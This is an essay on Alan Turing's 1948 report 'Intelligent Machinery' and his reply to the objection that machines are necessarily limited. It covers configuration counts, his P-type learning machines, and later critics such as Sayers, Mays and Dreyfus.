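# Turing's 1948 reply to the objection from the limited character of past machinery

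## The 1948 report and the objection drawn from earlier machines

"Intelligent Machinery" is a report that the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) wrote in the summer of 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in London, where he had been designing an electronic computer. The report is about whether machinery can show intelligent behaviour. Turing thought that most people assumed without argument that it cannot, and he listed five reasons for their attitude before making his own case. The third, lettered (c), is that the machines in use up to about 1940 could do very little, which led people to believe that all machinery must be similarly limited.

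Turing wrote the report after taking a year's leave. By the middle of 1947 the construction of his computer, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE, was going badly. He was discouraged and asked to spend twelve months in Cambridge. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin (a physicist and grandson of the naturalist), explained in a letter that July that Turing had so far designed the machine for work like that of the lower parts of the brain. He now wanted to find out how much of the work of the higher parts a machine could do, for example whether one could learn by experience. Turing never returned to the laboratory. He resigned in May 1948 for a post at Manchester University and finished the report that summer. Donald Michie, a wartime colleague, remembered his agitation over how his superiors would react: "A bit thin for a year's time off!" Darwin called the report a "schoolboy's essay"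 and thought it unfit to publish.

Turing's 1948 report went unpublished for twenty years. His biographer Andrew Hodges, in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, dates the first printing to 1968, in a collection on cybernetics, and the second to 1969. Copying errors in the second passed into Turing's *Collected Works*. They include small changes of wording and a false date. The 1969 editors stated that Turing wrote the report in September 1947, and their text has the Manchester computer working on 8 August 1947, where Turing wrote 8 July 1948. (A remark about the ACE that Turing marked "Sept 1947" may have misled them.) The date matters for objection (c) because Turing answers it by pointing to machines that existed, and the Manchester computer did not yet work in September 1947. Turing's typescript survives, and the King's College Cambridge catalogue entry, *AMT/C/11*, describes 37 numbered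 pages with corrections in his hand.

Readers now often come to the report for other things in it. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, for instance, study the chess experiment on its last page as a forerunner of the famous test of 1950. The five reasons stand at the beginning:

- (a) People are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and intellectuals have the most to lose.
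- (b) Some feel, on religious grounds, that the attempt to build such machines is a "Promethean irreverence", a theft from the gods.
- (c) The machinery of the recent past was so limited that it encouraged people to believe in a limit on all machinery.
- (d) Theorems by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing himself show that a machine for settling the truth of mathematical statements, if it may never make a mistake, will sometimes give no answer, whereas human beings seem able to go on finding stronger methods.
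- (e) Any intelligence in a machine is only a reflection of its creator's.

Objection (c), also short in the original, starts from "the very limited character of the machinery" that people had used until about 1940. Turing wrote that this had encouraged them to think machines were "necessarily limited to extremely straightforward, possibly even to repetitive, jobs". He illustrates the attitude with a quotation from the novelist Dorothy Sayers. The important word is "necessarily", because hardly anyone would deny that the machines of 1940 did simple jobs, and Turing did not deny it.

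Turing presents all five reasons as causes of the belief that intelligent machinery is impossible, which he says is "usually assumed without argument". He starts calling them objections only in the report's next section, where he excuses himself from refuting (a) and (b) because he considers them purely emotional. He names nobody who had argued for (c), though there had been some public discussion he could draw on, since the British press had covered "electronic brains" in 1946. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) dates the start of the open controversy, in which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson was Turing's chief opponent, to June 1949. Turing's (c) is therefore primarily an explanation of why people held the belief, and anyone who wants to test it as an argument has to construct that argument from what people at the time had seen.

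### What people had seen by 1940

In 1940 the word "computer" still usually meant a human clerk who calculated by fixed methods. Business, government and research establishments employed many thousands of them, according to *The Modern History of Computing* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A clerk might use a Brunsviga, a popular calculating machine. The clerk set the figures, turned a handle, read off the result and decided what to calculate next. Punched-card equipment sorted and counted cards by the holes in them. The Jacquard loom followed a chain of punched cards, and the weaver needed different cards for a different pattern.

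The differential analyser was much more impressive. Vannevar Bush built the first large automatic one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1931, and copies soon followed, including two in England made from the construction toy Meccano. It solved differential equations, which describe how quantities change. It represented numbers as physical magnitudes, such as the angle through which a shaft had turned. Each unit of the machine performed one operation, such as adding or integrating, and fed its result to other units. Solving a new equation meant reconnecting the units, and in Bush's mechanical version a skilled mechanic did this with a lead hammer.

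Examples like these can support a better argument than "every machine so far has been dull". Some of the machines could do a range of jobs. A loom could weave many patterns, and a differential analyser could solve many equations. But in every case a person had to change the machine from one job to the next, by turning the handle again, punching new cards or reconnecting the shafts, so the adaptability was in the people around the machine. That would also explain why improvement had made so little difference. A faster loom produces more cloth and a more precise analyser produces more decimal places, but neither is any closer to deciding what to do. On this view, the limit follows from what a machine is, a device that somebody has arranged for a purpose, and better engineering would not remove it.

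The view dates back at least to 1637, when René Descartes held that machines could not in practice match the diversity of human behaviour because, as Gonçalves summarises him, their mechanisms were limited to one function each. After three centuries of engineering, an ordinary observer still had little reason to disagree. The obvious counterexample was Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose mechanical computer whose next action would have depended on the results of earlier ones. But Babbage died in 1871 with only a model under construction, and nobody ever built the full machine, so a well-read person in 1940 could have known of the design but could not have seen it work.

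The limits of earlier machines had shaped ordinary speech. Turing cites two catchphrases, "acting like a machine" and "purely mechanical behaviour". In a 1947 lecture he had remarked that the first had become a synonym for lack of adaptability, which was a fair description of the Brunsviga calculator.

### Dorothy Sayers as a witness

Sayers is the only person Turing quotes in support of (c), and her subject was theology. *The Mind of the Maker* (1941) compares God's creation of the world with a writer's creation of a book. In the fourth chapter she argues that no single character or work contains the whole of an author, whose mind includes all the works and is more than their sum. She then applies this to God, as a living author whose work nobody has yet seen finished. She contrasts this with a God who completed the universe, "screwed the cap on His pen" and left it to run by itself. She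 thinks this second picture matches nothing we know, because no creation we know of keeps producing variety after its creator has left. She considers the answer that the universe is a vast machine, running until the fuel gives out, and replies in the passage that interested Turing that "we have no experience of machines that produce variety of their own accord". She adds that it is in the nature of a machine "to do the same thing over and over again".

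Printed editions of the report disagree about where the quotation from Sayers ends. It should include the four sentences after the one about God and His pen, among them those on St Augustine and on machines. All four appear consecutively in Sayers's book, and Turing's text differs from hers only in small details, such as "until" for "till". If the quotation marks close before these sentences, Turing seems to assert the view he goes on to deny.

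Sayers was drawing a conclusion about God, not about whether machines can think, and she expected every reader to grant her premise that machines are dull. She is therefore very good evidence that this view was "assumed without argument", but a poor representative of those who argued for it. She also conflates two claims. The first, that a machine repeats itself, is the crude form of objection (c). The second, that a machine produces nothing new of its own accord however long it runs, is the subtle form. Turing probably had this second claim in mind when he wrote of "more subtle forms" of the objection, though he never defined them.

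Her next sentences, which Turing left out, show that she had seen the difference. She concedes that the comparison with a machine might have some force if the machine were a kind of kaleidoscope, shuffling the physical pieces of the universe until it had gone through every arrangement. Such a machine need not repeat itself for an enormous time, but in her opinion it still would not do as a model of human invention. A kaleidoscope has to break up one pattern to make the next, while invention adds to what is already there. Perhaps the matter that composed Cervantes must disperse before it can compose Dickens, but Don Quixote did not have to disappear to make room for Mr Pickwick.

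This objection is stronger than the one Turing quoted, because showing that a machine can run for a very long time without repeating itself does not answer it. But it rests on the assumption that the machine cannot store its patterns. A kaleidoscope loses each pattern because it has nowhere to keep it. A machine that can record one pattern while forming another avoids this defect, up to the limit of its storage, though whether it then invents anything is a separate question.

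### After 1940

Machines of a different kind were already appearing when Sayers published. In 1941 Konrad Zuse had a general-purpose digital computer, later known as the Z3, running in Berlin. It used relays, small electrically driven switches whose moving parts make them slow. Electronic valves have no moving parts and work far faster. From February 1944 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England used Colossus, an electronic machine whose first version contained about 1,600 valves, and by the end of the war they had ten such machines. Turing had worked at Bletchley Park, but the Official Secrets Act kept Colossus out of public discussion until the 1970s, which may be why the example in his report is American.

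That example is ENIAC, which J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built at the University of Pennsylvania for the United States Army, mainly to calculate tables for aiming artillery. It was completed in 1945. ENIAC was larger and more flexible than Colossus, but like Colossus and the differential analyser, it needed people to reconfigure it for each new job, in its case by resetting plugs and switches. A defender of objection (c) could fairly say that ENIAC was a very fast machine of the old sort, which still relied on its operators to adapt it.

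Turing had found a way around this limitation in theory in 1936. He described an abstract machine with an unlimited memory and a scanner that moves along it one symbol at a time, reading and writing. The machine's instructions are symbols in the same memory. One such machine can therefore do the work of any other. Given a description of another machine in its memory, it carries out that machine's operations step by step. Turing called this a universal machine. A real one has a finite memory and can imitate others only within that limit. Even so, people can program one machine to do many jobs instead of building a separate machine for each. The 1948 report describes this as replacing an engineering problem with the "office work" of programming.

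Max Newman, who headed the computing laboratory at Manchester, explained to the Royal Society in March 1948 how this works in practice, using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. The machine stores numbers in numbered "houses". An order might consist of the four numbers 11, 13, 27 and 4, where 4 means "add". The machine then adds the contents of houses 11 and 13, puts the sum in house 27 and goes on to the next order. Another kind of order makes it jump to a different place in the list if some condition holds. Because the orders are themselves numbers in houses, the machine can operate on them as it does on any other number and so change what it will do later, which no loom or desk calculator could do.

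Few electronic computers existed in the summer of 1948. The Manchester machine, built by the engineers F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn, made its first calculation on 21 June with a program of seventeen instructions. Turing's report, written within weeks, includes it among existing machines. Turing had specified the ACE in 1945, down to circuit designs and an estimated cost of £11,200, but the National Physical Laboratory had yet to build it, and a small pilot model did not run a program until May 1950. ENIAC was the only one of the three that had existed for more than a few weeks, and it is the machine Turing names in answering the objection.

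## Turing's two-part reply

Turing answers objection (c) in two sentences. In the first, he writes that the crude form is "refuted at once by the actual existence of machinery" such as ENIAC, which can go through immense numbers of operations without repeating itself. He puts the number for the ACE at about 10^60,000, assuming nothing breaks down. In the second, he says he will deal with the more subtle forms in sections 11 and 12 of the report. Readers can find these sections by number in Copeland (2004), *The Essential Turing*, which keeps Turing's own numbering. The 1968 and 1969 editions did not keep it.

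### Counting configurations

The number comes from counting a machine's possible configurations. Turing was thinking of machines that move in distinct steps, and a configuration is one complete internal state of such a machine, with every wheel, switch and stored digit in a particular position. A machine with N possible configurations has a storage capacity of log2 N, the exponent that turns 2 into N, measured in binary digits, or bits. One switch has two configurations and a capacity of 1 bit, while ten switches have 1,024 configurations and a capacity of 10 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of configurations.

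Turing's report lists some capacities, "very roughly". The right-hand column below converts them into numbers of configurations. (Multiplying the capacity by 0.301 gives the power of ten.)

| Machine | Storage capacity in binary digits | Possible configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Brunsviga desk calculator | 90 | about 10^27 |
| ENIAC without cards, fixed programme | 600 | about 10^181 |
| Manchester machine, 8 July 1948 | 1,100 | about 10^331 |
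| ACE as proposed | 60,000 | about 10^18,062 |

Turing also included a row for ENIAC with punched cards, and his draft gives its capacity as infinite, presumably because operators could keep supplying fresh cards. He adds that memory capacity, more than anything else, determines how complex a machine's behaviour can be.

A machine with N configurations, no random element and no input must repeat a configuration within N steps. After N steps it has been through N + 1 configurations, counting the one it started in, and since only N exist, at least one has occurred twice. Because each configuration determines the next, the machine then repeats the same cycle forever. Turing mentions this in the report. Strictly speaking, then, Sayers was right about any finite machine of this kind, but Turing answers that the repetition can be too far off to matter.

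The repetition can also come very early, because N is only an upper limit. Turing gives the example of five units wired together at random, each in state 0 or 1, so the network has 32 possible configurations. In the run he writes out, it passes through three of them and then alternates between two others for ever, never reaching the remaining 27.

The figure of 10^60,000 does not fit Turing's table. An ACE with 60,000 binary digits has only about 10^18,062 configurations. It would need about 199,000 digits to go through 10^60,000. Turing had described an ACE of that size in his 1947 lecture, with 200 tubes of mercury that each held 1,024 digits as pulses of sound. He rounded the total to 200,000 digits, and 2^200,000 is about 10^60,206. He may have based the sentence on this larger store and the table on a smaller one, or he may have put a power of ten into the table where a power of two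 belonged. The report has no derivation of either figure, so the reason for the mismatch is unclear.

Turing certainly knew how to convert powers of 2 to powers of 10. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he gives the Manchester machine, by then much larger, about 2^165,000 states and correctly converts this to about 10^50,000. A few lines later he adds up the parts of its store and gets 174,380 digits, not 165,000, so he evidently didn't mind being approximate with numbers like these.

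### How much the large number proves

The discrepancy does not affect the argument, since no machine could get through even the smallest number in the table. Turing estimates how many steps a machine could take in practice by assuming that light has to travel at least a centimetre between steps and that nobody will wait more than 100 years for an answer. Light travels 3 × 10^10 centimetres in a second and a century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the limit is about 10^20 steps. A machine needs only 67 binary digits to avoid repetition for that long.

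The Brunsviga, a desk calculator, has a memory capacity of 90 binary digits. By this standard it could also go a century without returning to an earlier configuration, yet desk calculators were among the machines that had given people their low opinion of machinery. A plain counter is an even simpler case. It adds 1 at every step and never shows the same number twice until it is full. Sayers could fairly have replied that adding 1 is doing the same thing over and over again. Her phrase can mean returning to the same state or following the same rule, and the large number of states is an answer to her only if she meant returning to the same state.

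Unlike a desk calculator, ENIAC went through a long calculation automatically, without a clerk to start each operation, and the results so far could determine the next step. Turing called such a choice "discrimination" and gave an example in his 1947 lecture. To find 1/a, the ACE would start from a guess u, replace it with u + u(1 − au), and repeat with the new value. If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next values are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.24999936. The quantity 1 − au measures the error, and each round squares it, so it falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and then to 0.0016. After each round the machine tests whether the error is small enough, and if so it goes on to something else. Turing compared this to an aeroplane that circles over an aerodrome and asks for permission to land after each circle.

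The instructions in this loop never change, but the programmer does not need to know how many rounds the machine will make. Long calculations depend on using the same instructions again on new numbers, so the repetition is not a defect. Turing calculated that if the ACE's whole store held instructions and the machine obeyed each one only once, it could work for sixteen seconds at most. Discrimination seems a better answer to the crude form than 10^60,000, because the machine is doing something that a clerk used to have to do. Turing had explained discrimination in public the year before, but in replying to (c) he relied on the number.

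### A machine that learns from reward and punishment

The subtle form of the objection is that a machine could do all this and still produce nothing new of its own accord. Turing had already granted part of this in a letter to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, probably written in 1946. He wrote that the ACE in its ordinary "disciplined" use would be "necessarily devoid of anything that could be called originality". But he saw nothing in its construction that obliged people to use it only that way, and it could also try out variations in its behaviour and accept or reject them.

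In the 1948 report, Turing compares machines with educated people. A university graduate has spent twenty years in contact with other people, many of whom were deliberately trying to change how the graduate behaves. Turing calls this influence "interference" and thinks it would be unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with the graduate. This is a good point against the words "of its own accord". If human beings also produce little without teaching, the dullness of untaught machines is not evidence of a limit peculiar to machinery. To show that teaching would work on a machine, however, Turing needed one he could teach.

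Turing designed a machine on paper and called it a P-type machine. Its description is incomplete, so in some of its states, which Turing calls situations, nothing yet determines what comes next. When the machine reaches such a situation, the operator uses a random digit to make the choice and records it as tentative. A pleasure signal from the teacher makes all the tentative entries permanent. A pain signal erases them, so the choices have to be made at random again. Turing suggested writing the tentative entries in pencil and the permanent ones in ink.

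His small example has five situations. The number of the situation after *s* is the remainder when either 2*s* or 2*s* + 1 is divided by 5, with a remainder of 0 meaning situation 5. Turing calls the two possibilities alternative 0 and alternative 1.

| Situation | Visible action | What decides the alternative | Next situation (alternative 0) | Next situation (alternative 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
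| 1 | A | chance, then training | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B | chance, then training | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | chance, then training | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | a sense line | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | a memory unit | 5 | 1 |

The sense line is a wire that the teacher can set to 0 or 1 to communicate without reward or punishment. The memory unit is a switch that the machine sets to 1 in situation 2 and to 0 in situation 4.

In the run Turing writes out, the machine starts in situation 3 and performs action B. Alternative 0 comes up, and twice 3 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the machine moves to situation 1 and performs A. There it takes alternative 1, and 2 × 1 + 1 brings it back to 3. Both entries are now in the table, so without interference the machine alternates between the two situations. It performs BABABAB, the kind of behaviour Sayers thought natural to machines.

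Then the teacher gives a pain signal, which erases both entries. The next time the machine leaves situation 1, alternative 0 is chosen at random, so the machine goes to situation 2 and from there to 4. In situation 4, its next move depends on the sense line. While the teacher keeps the line at 1, the machine stays in situation 4 (2 × 4 + 1 is 9, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5) and performs A each time. When the teacher changes the line to 0, the machine goes on to situation 3. The observer sees BAAABB after the old alternation.

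So a machine's repetition can be temporary, and a signal can end it without anyone rebuilding the machine. The pain signal only removed the old behaviour and carried no information about what should replace it. The new behaviour came from random digits and the teacher's setting of the sense line.

### Training a universal machine

Turing also trained a much larger P-type machine, again on paper, aiming to turn it into a universal machine. It had about 1,000 situations, a ring of 64 memory squares and a main store of 2^32 binary digits (about 4.3 billion). The 32 even-numbered squares of the ring held the address of the main-store digit in use.

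Turing began the training by running the machine for a long time under continuous pain, so that no choice could become fixed, while he varied some of the sense lines. By watching its visible actions for some thousands of steps, he worked out how to tell which situation it was in. He then reduced the punishment and found out which situations depended on the sense lines and, with more difficulty, which depended on the memory units. He had now reconstructed the machine's table with all the trainable entries still blank, and he worked out how to fill them in to get a universal machine. Finally, he let the machine wander at random, giving pain for each wrong choice and pleasure for each right one. He also punished irrelevant choices, because otherwise the machine might have got trapped in a ring of irrelevant situations.

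The finished machine worked. Each of its instructions consisted of four 32-digit addresses, 128 digits in all. The machine took the digits *p* and *q* from two of the addresses, wrote 1 − *pq* at a third and looked for its next instruction at the fourth. The value of 1 − *pq* is 0 if both digits are 1, and otherwise 1. Combinations of this operation can produce every other logical operation.

Turing called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing", since it was not much like teaching a child. He had analysed the pupil completely and designed the finished product before giving it any useful lessons. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, judge that the experiments "were not a success" as a search for teaching methods, because the method required considerable intelligence from the trainer. They think general training methods later became possible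 through connections whose strength a training procedure can adjust by small amounts, so that a system can approach the desired state gradually. Turing seems not to have considered such connections.

In 1950 Turing again described the teaching method as too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful. He was even stricter in 1951. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes him as saying that it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that they built it up into "a previously intended form", but that this would be "a gross form of cheating". He was not talking about the P-type machine, but he had given that machine a previously intended form. By his own later standard, the experiment can hardly count as evidence that a machine learned something its teacher had not already worked out.

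Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* provides some, though limited, evidence that a P-type machine can learn without a trainer who knows the answer. In a computer experiment, simulated mice had to find food by smell, and relief from hunger took the place of the pleasure signal. Rouly also gave them a library of ready-made actions, which was not in Turing's design. Of the 255 mice with P-type controllers, only three learned to survive. They did so by staying near the food, and lasted so long that Rouly had to stop them. No mice survived in a comparison group without the learning mechanism. Rouly considers the P-type machine little more than a "hill-climber", a procedure that moves towards whatever improves its position at the moment.

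Turing had hoped for a more interesting result, in which a machine incorporated old routines into new ones. A machine taught to add, for example, might later be taught to multiply by repeated addition, using its existing addition routine. This would have set it apart from Sayers's kaleidoscope, since it could still add after learning to multiply. Turing could picture in some detail how this might happen, but he found paper experiments too laborious to do on a sufficient scale. He expected electronic machines to make the work feasible. One could program a teaching policy into the computer, leave it running, and then "break in as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to check the learning machine's progress.

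### Discipline, initiative and search

Even a perfect version of the training experiment would have ended with a universal machine, which engineers already knew how to design. Turing acknowledges this problem in section 12 of his report, where he writes that an intelligent mind needs both discipline and initiative. Discipline is the ability to follow instructions reliably, and a universal machine has it in the most extreme form. Earlier in the report, he imagines a person with only discipline, who would have no common sense, would obey the most ridiculous orders without flinching and would sink into a coma when the orders ran out. Initiative is whatever else intelligence requires. Turing says that this "will have to serve as a definition", but it gives no way to tell whether a given machine has any initiative.

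Turing proposes two ways of getting initiative into a machine. In what he calls the direct method, people start with a disciplined computer and program it to do every kind of job they can, whether or not it is economical. They gradually leave more decisions to the machine, until its behaviour follows from a fairly small number of general principles. Once these are general enough, interference is no longer necessary and the machine has "grown up". The other method is to start with an unorganised machine and train it for discipline and initiative together. Turing thinks people should try both. He has no results from either, since his own experiment aimed only at discipline.

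Turing's most definite statement about initiative is that problems requiring it typically have the form "Find a number n such that...". This form includes, for example, the search for a program that does a certain job, because each possible program can be given its own whole number. The crudest method is to test 1, 2, 3 and so on until one works. Turing points out that this succeeds only in the simplest cases, because the number assigned to the desired program will normally lie between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. Even the lower figure is about 10^301, far more than the 10^20 steps he set as the limit for any practical machine.

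As an improvement, Turing suggests programming the computer with a system of logic, such as that of Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The rules of logic often allow more than one next step in a proof, so the machine would still search, but through possible sequences of steps, until it proved a theorem whose form supplied the solution. He calls a search "intellectual" when a brain carries it out for combinations with particular properties, and he expected research on intelligent machinery to be largely concerned with such searches. On Temtsin and Bartneck's reading, intelligence appears in what a search produces, so an observer could judge it without knowing how the machine had searched.

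Search gives Turing a better reply to Sayers's kaleidoscope than any number of configurations could. A search tests what it finds and stops, or keeps the result, when something passes, whereas a kaleidoscope goes through its patterns without selecting any. But a machine that tried every arrangement would need far more time than anyone has, as the figures for programs show. It would have to avoid most of the possibilities, and Turing's report offers only the suggestion about logic as a way to do that. That suggestion has the same difficulty, because the number of possible proofs also grows enormously with their length.

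Turing mentions two other searches, both successful. The first, which he calls cultural, is the human community's search for new techniques. Each person absorbs the existing ones for about twenty years and then perhaps adds a very few discoveries. The second is evolution, a search for combinations of genes, with survival as the test. He thinks its "remarkable success" confirms to some extent that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. Though he does not make the connection, evolution is also the report's closest thing to a counterexample to the subtle form, since on the usual scientific account it produces new designs with nobody choosing among them. It has had billions of years to do this, far longer than the century Turing allowed his machines.

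## What experience of past machines can show

Turing's 1948 reply relies on existing machines and on experiments he hoped to make. In a 1947 lecture, a 1950 paper and a radio talk from about 1951, he instead responded to the same objection by asking how much people could have learned about machinery in general from the machines they had seen.

### The versions of 1947, 1950 and 1951

In February 1947 Turing lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. Near the end he considered the charge that an intelligent machine is a contradiction in terms, since "acting like a machine" had come to mean a lack of adaptability. He thought the reason was obvious. Past machines had "very little storage", and there had been no question of their having any discretion. A machine's discretion depends partly on what its users allow, and Turing said users had so far treated computing machines as slaves,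 giving them only jobs they had thought out in detail. If nobody has let a machine depart from a plan, the fact that it never has is poor evidence of what it could do.

Turing then described a machine that could sometimes change its own instructions. After a while the instructions might be unrecognizable, but the machine might still be doing worthwhile calculations. He compared it to a pupil whose work goes well beyond his master's teaching, and said he would feel obliged to call such a machine intelligent. He thought experiments could begin once a machine had a reasonably large memory. He guessed that the brain holds about ten billion binary digits, and that a few million might be enough for real progress in a limited field such as chess.

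The 1950 paper has the fullest analysis of why people doubted machines. Turing collects claims of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X", where X might be to have initiative, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do something really new. People usually offer no support for these claims, and he believes they rest mostly on scientific induction, drawing a general conclusion from observed cases. A man has seen thousands of machines that were ugly, varied little in their behaviour, and were each made for a very limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He naturally concludes that all machines must be like this. The reasoning is largely unconscious, like that of a burnt child who avoids the fire.

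Turing objected to how small the sample was rather than to induction itself. He suggested in the same paper that a machine might use induction and would sometimes go wrong. The "works and customs of mankind" vary so much between places and periods that a reliable conclusion needs cases from a great many of both. Otherwise people reason like most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also gave an example of this induction failing. A few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, people did not believe him if he listed their properties without describing their construction, presumably because they were judging by older machines.

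Turing blamed many of the old machines' limits on storage. He wrote that the criticism that a machine cannot have much diversity of behaviour "is just a ...". This goes too far, because a large store does not guarantee variety, although a small one prevents it. His own network of five units, for example, used only five of its 32 configurations. He was right that the old machines had too little storage for much variety, but they may have lacked other things as well.

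Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, starts from the common claim "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He admits that many people find the available machinery a powerful argument for it. Most commercial machines do one specific job quickly and reliably, often by repeating the same operations. People had seen such a one-sided sample of machines partly because manufacturers built what customers would pay for, and mill owners, for example, had no use for a loom that changed its pattern by itself.

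Turing replied that "to a mathematical logician this argument is not available", because machines that do something very close to thinking are known to be theoretically possible. One such machine could check a formal proof in the system of *Principia Mathematica*, or find out whether a formula of that system is provable or disprovable. If the formula is neither, the machine runs for ever without an answer, but he thought this was not very different from mathematicians working for hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem. In 1947 and 1950 he explained why experience misled people, while in 1948 he offered a counterexample to their generalisation. The counterexample is only theoretical, however, and his opponents would deny that checking proofs comes close to thinking.

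### Two explanations that fit the same machines

Suppose that every machine people had seen by 1940 was limited either because it was a machine or because it had very little storage. Both explanations predict that a machine with little storage will be limited, so the observations are equally probable on either. Someone who thought the first explanation three times as likely as the second before seeing any machines should still think so after seeing thousands with little storage. Only a machine with a great deal of storage could have provided evidence for one explanation over the other, and nobody had one in 1940.

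Comparing a loom with a human brain cannot show which of their differences matters. Turing estimated that the brain has vastly more storage, but it is also alive, and whether it is a kind of machine is part of the dispute.

The observations therefore give no reason to prefer either the pessimistic explanation or Turing's. Besides having little storage, the old machines were all slow, were each designed for a purpose, and did not learn. Turing thought learning was essential. He said that a machine without it, even one elaborate enough to do well in any given range of tests, would give itself away by making the same sort of mistake over and over. This is close to Sayers's complaint about repetition, which Turing accepts for any machine that cannot learn.

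Explaining where a belief came from has a similar weakness. If people believed in a limit on all machinery only because they had grown up among looms and desk calculators, their belief had no good support but could still have been true. The English child is wrong about French because France exists, but a child on an island whose inhabitants were the only people in the world could reason the same way and be right. To show that his opponents were wrong, and not merely hasty, Turing needed an example of a machine that exceeded the supposed limit.

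Turing was willing to rely on long experience in other cases. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes a May 1951 broadcast in which he says that pigs or rats might in theory supersede us. He says we no longer worry about this because we have lived with them for so long without their intelligence increasing much, and we feel that it could not happen for several million years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. The induction about pigs is better than the one about machines because pigs change very slowly, while engineers in 1951 were changing the storage and speed of computers every few years.

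### What else Turing needed to show

Turing could support the positive claim that a machine could be intelligent with universality, the example of the brain, or learning. In 1950 he used universality to discuss Ada Lovelace's 1842 remark that Babbage's Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree had commented that this did not rule out a machine that learns, although the machines of her time did not seem able to learn. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine may in a sense have had this ability without Lovelace having any evidence of it. The Engine was universal, so if any machine that moves in distinct steps can learn, the Engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

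This is a strong argument against judging a universal machine by watching it, because an observer sees only the programs written so far. But the argument is conditional, because universality lets one machine copy another's abilities without showing that any machine has the ability in question.

If the brain were a machine of the right kind, a universal machine could copy it. Turing conceded that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", since a small error in the size of a nerve impulse may have large effects. He replied that this would make no difference in the imitation game, his test in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell from their typed answers which is which. To support this, he compared the nervous system to the differential analyser, a simpler machine that is also continuous. A sceptic can accept the comparison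 and still doubt that a digital machine of any practical size could imitate a brain closely enough.

Turing had a design for a machine that learns, but he reported no trial of it. In the 1951 talk, he describes a machine that keeps an indexed, chronological list of every statement it has received or made and every move it has played. Before each choice, it looks up what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. A schoolmaster would educate it without detailed knowledge of its inner workings. This would avoid the main weakness of the P-type experiment, in which the teacher had analysed the pupil completely. Turing said that the machine's "actual reaction" to circumstances would have to prove his contention, "if indeed it can be proved at all".

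Turing had established only one of these premises, universality, and he did not hide that the others were conjectures. In 1950 he wrote that conjectures do no harm as long as people make clear which statements are conjectures and which are proved facts.

### Mays on the limits of mechanical progress

In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), an early philosophical reply from Turing's own university, Mays agrees that machines for logic and mathematics are "very different from the steam-engines, printing-presses and looms" of everyday life. He suggests calling them "artifices" to avoid the association with clanging metal. He still denies that the new machines think, but his denial does not rely on the sample of machines that Turing criticised.

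Mays's main reason is that a correct result does not show how a person or machine reached it. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin into a newspaper has not exercised judgement. Mays holds that thinking involves private experience, which we do not attribute to machines. If he is right, more storage would make no difference. But this is a separate objection from (c), and no record of what machines have done could support or refute it.

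Mays came closer to (c) when he discussed Turing's question whether a computer with adequate storage, greater speed and a suitable program could play the imitation game. He replied that nobody could know for fifty years, because something can be logically possible but physically impossible. His example was that there may be no logical reason why elephants should not have wings. He believed, though he admitted he might be mistaken, that engineers were already finding an optimum limit to the size of computing machines. He also cited Lewis Mumford, a historian of technology, who thought in 1934 that the printing press, the water turbine and even the telephone system had reached the limit of their development.

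This argument is a better induction than "every machine so far has been dull", because it concerns how technologies develop and gives a reason to doubt that machines could have the storage Turing needed. If computers could not grow much, small storage might be a permanent feature of machinery after all. However, Mays had very little evidence about computers, which were only a few years old, and Mumford had none. Mays's electronic brain, the size of the Empire State Building and powered by Niagara Falls, also assumes that a machine with much more storage has to be much bigger.

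### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

By the 1960s people were also generalising from the successes of computers. According to a later account quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), for instance, John McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Open Philanthropy also quotes a history of the field that describes early researchers who believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence.

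The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this optimism had no basis. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he examined game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found early success followed by unexpected difficulties. Translation researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many expected a working system soon. Ten years and about 16 million dollars later, they still had not solved the problem of choosing the right translation of a word from its context. Dreyfus quoted the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said that researchers had solved many problems but "just the simplest ones". Dreyfus wrote that, by the field's definition of progress, climbing a tree would count as "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel.

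People tend to solve the easiest problems first, so their early successes are a biased sample of all problems. This is a good argument, and it is the counterpart of Turing's, since looms and desk calculators were a biased sample of possible machines. Neither sample is a sound basis for predicting what later machines will do.

But Dreyfus himself predicted that significant progress on two of his four types of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He argued this partly from human thought, which he believed used forms of information processing, such as tolerating ambiguity, that digital computers could not reproduce. He also argued from the lack of progress, which left him open to the same criticism as the people Turing had in mind.

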